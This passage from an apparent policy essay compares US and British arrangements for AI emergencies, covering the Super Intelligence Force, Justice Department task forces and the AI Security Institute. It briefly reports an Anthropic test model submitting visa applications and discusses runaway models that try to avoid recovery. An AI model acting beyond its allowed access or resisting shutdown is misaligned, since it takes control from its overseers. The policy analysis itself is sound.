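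Reports also differ on how long the force will last. According to CNA, the White House said in its account of the meeting that the group was established for 120 days, which would end on February 12, 2027. Financial Express and UA.News describe the 120 days as the time allowed for a report on AI's risks. Clayton's group could continue indefinitely if the deadline applies only to the report, but if it applies to the group, the United States will need another coordinator within weeks of receiving the group's advice.

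#### Who would be in charge

Michael's committee comes closest to owning a plan. He is supposed to develop ways for companies to give the government early warning of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". (A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards.) UA.News reports that the charter also lets the force consider automated alerts and asking Congress to make such warnings compulsory. Automated alerts would help a good deal, since a company under attack from its own model may be too busy to contact the government.

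Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that, by its first meeting, the force was already dealing with an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", among other failings. But NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* notes that the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, so there was little to enforce the warning apart from federal agencies' existing powers and a few state laws.

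It is much less clear who would direct the response after a warning arrives. Clayton has the highest position in the force and access to the president, but under PPD-41 his office only supplies intelligence during a cyberattack, while the Justice Department and Homeland Security do most of the work. An intelligence chief is also an awkward choice to run a domestic emergency, because American law restricts what intelligence agencies may do at home. Unless a later unpublished directive has changed these roles, the government could spend the first hours of an AI emergency on the kind of argument the health department and FEMA had in 2020.

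There is a reasonable case for the administration's approach. Within two weeks it gave senior officials specific tasks and a deadline, and an official who already runs the intelligence agencies will hear early if a foreign government steals a model. Congress might take years to agree on a permanent office, and could design it badly while the technology is changing so fast. Temporary coordinators have also led to standing offices. Ron Klain's months as Ebola czar, for example, led to the White House pandemic directorate. The February report could recommend a permanent owner for AI emergencies.

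Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat and an early critic of the force, told CNN that it was no substitute for legislation and safeguards. Politico reported that several influential Republican senators had not heard about the force before it was announced. That could be a problem if it needs Congress to give its work a legal basis.

#### Two early changes of leadership

The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the force would answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Within weeks, after the November elections, Stephen Miller replaced Wiles. If the charter assigns the duty to the chief of staff rather than to Wiles by name, Miller inherited it on his first day, but he still had to learn what the force was doing. Any record of his briefing would be early evidence of whether the arrangement depends on particular people.

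A handover at the Justice Department is better documented. In January 2026 Attorney General Pam Bondi announced an AI task force. Her successor, Todd Blanche, replaced it on October 13 with a Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over the earlier group's staff and open cases, ExecutiveGov reports. Blanche's memorandum makes the new group the department's main contact with Clayton's force, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The memorandum also names the offices that must send representatives, so a later attorney general can see who does the work.

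Most of that work is deciding whom to investigate or sue, which usually comes after an emergency. The memorandum excuses prosecutors from notifying the task force when public safety is at immediate risk. This is sensible for prosecutors, but the task force may learn of an emergency after everyone else involved.

### What would bind a new president in January 2029

Very little of this would bind a new administration.

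| Arrangement | What it rests on | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | A Commerce Department decision | Another department decision |
| AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | Executive Order 14409 | A new executive order |
| Super Intelligence Force | A charter of October 2026 | The 120-day limit, or the president |
| White House accord | Voluntary promises by companies | A company's withdrawal |
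| Justice Department task force | The attorney general's memorandum | A new attorney general |

Congress could put any of these in law before a new president takes office in 2029. The existing federal AI statute, passed in 2020, is mostly about research and standards. Unless Congress acts, the new president could legally start again, and no official would have a legal duty to show her the earlier plans.

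Under a new administration, career staff at the FBI, CISA and CAISI would probably still know most of the plan and would keep their ordinary powers. But the administration could lose the connection between the agencies, such as the agreement on whom a company calls and which official decides what to do next. Clayton and his deputies hold that knowledge, and they are political appointees who would normally leave on January 20.

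The change of name could also make plans a little harder to find. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that the order does not change earlier documents or statutes, so the two terms have the same legal meaning for now. But plans written before September 2026 will refer to AI, while later ones will refer to SI. A new official who searches for one term could miss plans that use the other, particularly if a later president changes the name back.

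### Britain's AI Security Institute

Changes of government have disrupted Britain's institute less. It began as a taskforce that the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak set up in 2023, and became the AI Safety Institute that November. When Labour won the election of July 2024, the institute stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and kept its chairman, the investor Ian Hogarth. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He added a team on criminal misuse, shared with the Home Office, and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle moved to another department that September, and the institute continued under his successor, Liz Kendall.

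It survived largely because British civil servants keep their jobs when ministers change. A new government replaces only the ministers and a small number of political advisers. Britain has no equivalent of the American transition, since a prime minister who loses an election usually leaves office the next day. Officials prepare for this by talking to the opposition before the vote and writing briefs for whoever wins. A new technology secretary could learn about an AI emergency plan on her first morning from the people who wrote it.

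The institute has no founding statute. In November 2024 Kyle planned to legislate to make it more independent, but ministers can still merge, rename or close it without asking Parliament. Its parent department dates only from February 2023, when Sunak created it. The institute has no legal power to demand a model or order a company to stop running one. It depends on agreements with developers, which have generally wanted its help but could refuse to cooperate if its findings began to cost them money.

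British law does give the staff some protection. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act of 2010 requires civil servants to be impartial and, in most cases, to be hired on merit through open competition. Congress did roughly the reverse with the American pandemic office, protecting the post but not the people. The British arrangement seems better for a contingency plan, because experienced staff can rebuild a closed office more easily than new staff can regain lost experience.

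The institute's specialists are unlikely to lose their jobs because of an election, but they might leave for better-paid ones. Many came from AI companies, which can pay them far more than the government does. The institute's flexibility is also useful, since Kyle could add a team on crime without waiting for Parliament to amend a law.

#### Who would run the response

Britain's AI Security Institute would advise in an emergency but would not run the response. The government assigns each major risk to a lead department. If an emergency is too big for one department, the Cabinet Office convenes ministers and officials in a crisis committee called COBR. The technology department would be the natural lead for an AI emergency. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, would handle the technical side of a cyberattack, and the health department would lead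 on a disease made with AI's help.

The British arrangement is clearer than the American one because COBR already exists, meets often for floods and terrorist attacks, and has permanent staff, so even a minister who had never thought about AI would know where to go. Its weaker part is the reliance on the technology department to lead. In July 2024 the public inquiry into COVID-19 recommended that Britain stop relying on one department to prepare for emergencies that affect the whole country, and put the Cabinet Office in charge instead. The health department had led on pandemics and could not make the rest of the government prepare. The technology department is younger and has less experience of emergencies, so it might struggle even more to make the energy and transport departments prepare for a runaway model.

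Britain also has broad emergency powers under the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004. The government can make temporary regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including by disrupting energy, money or communications. It could probably use these regulations to make a British data center shut down a model. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case.

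The powers apply only inside Britain, but most of the leading AI companies and many of their data centers are in the United States. In a serious loss of control, one of COBR's first decisions might be to call Washington. The British institute has worked with CAISI for years, so its staff would know whom to call there, but CAISI could not order a shutdown either. British ministers would need to reach the American official in charge, and despite Britain's better continuity, they might not know whether that was Clayton, Michael or somebody at Homeland Security.

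### Proposals for AI emergency plans

Researchers have proposed several kinds of plan, which differ in who is responsible. *AI Emergency Preparedness* is addressed to the US government as a whole. It uses methods from counterterrorism and pandemic planning to examine how well the government could detect, prevent and respond to each of its three scenarios. The scenarios are useful because they make officials ask practical questions, such as who would notice that a model's weights had been stolen and who would decide whether to tell other companies.

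The response to a scenario needs an owner, even if a good scenario itself does not. Agencies that already deal with spies and disease would handle stolen model weights and biological weapons. No agency is similarly prepared for loss of control, since no federal department has ever had to recover a machine that was trying to avoid recovery. Loss of control most needs a named owner, but it is also the emergency that every agency can most easily treat as another agency's responsibility.

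In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams list what a developer could do about a dangerous model after release. They recommend that each developer keep a dedicated team to design and maintain its response plans, which would make companies the owners. A developer can act faster than a government because it controls access to the model. But as OpenAI's repeated reorganizations suggest, a company can close or rearrange such a team at any time, so a government plan that begins with a call to that team needs another contact as a backup.

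In Britain, Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, proposed in *AI Incident Reporting* (2024) that the technology department build the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to AI incidents, perhaps starting with a trial database. Assigning this work to a department protects it from turnover better than assigning it to a team or a minister, because the department's permanent staff outlast both. A database would also give those staff regular work on minor incidents, so they would know which companies answer the phone and find out quickly when a number stops working.

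Governments could start on all of these proposals without creating a new agency. In the United States, the White House could designate a career official as deputy to whoever leads on AI emergencies, to keep the plan current and brief each new superior. The transition exercise before the January 2029 inauguration could also use a runaway model as its scenario. That would show the incoming team who is supposed to respond to a company's warning, if the outgoing team has decided this by then.
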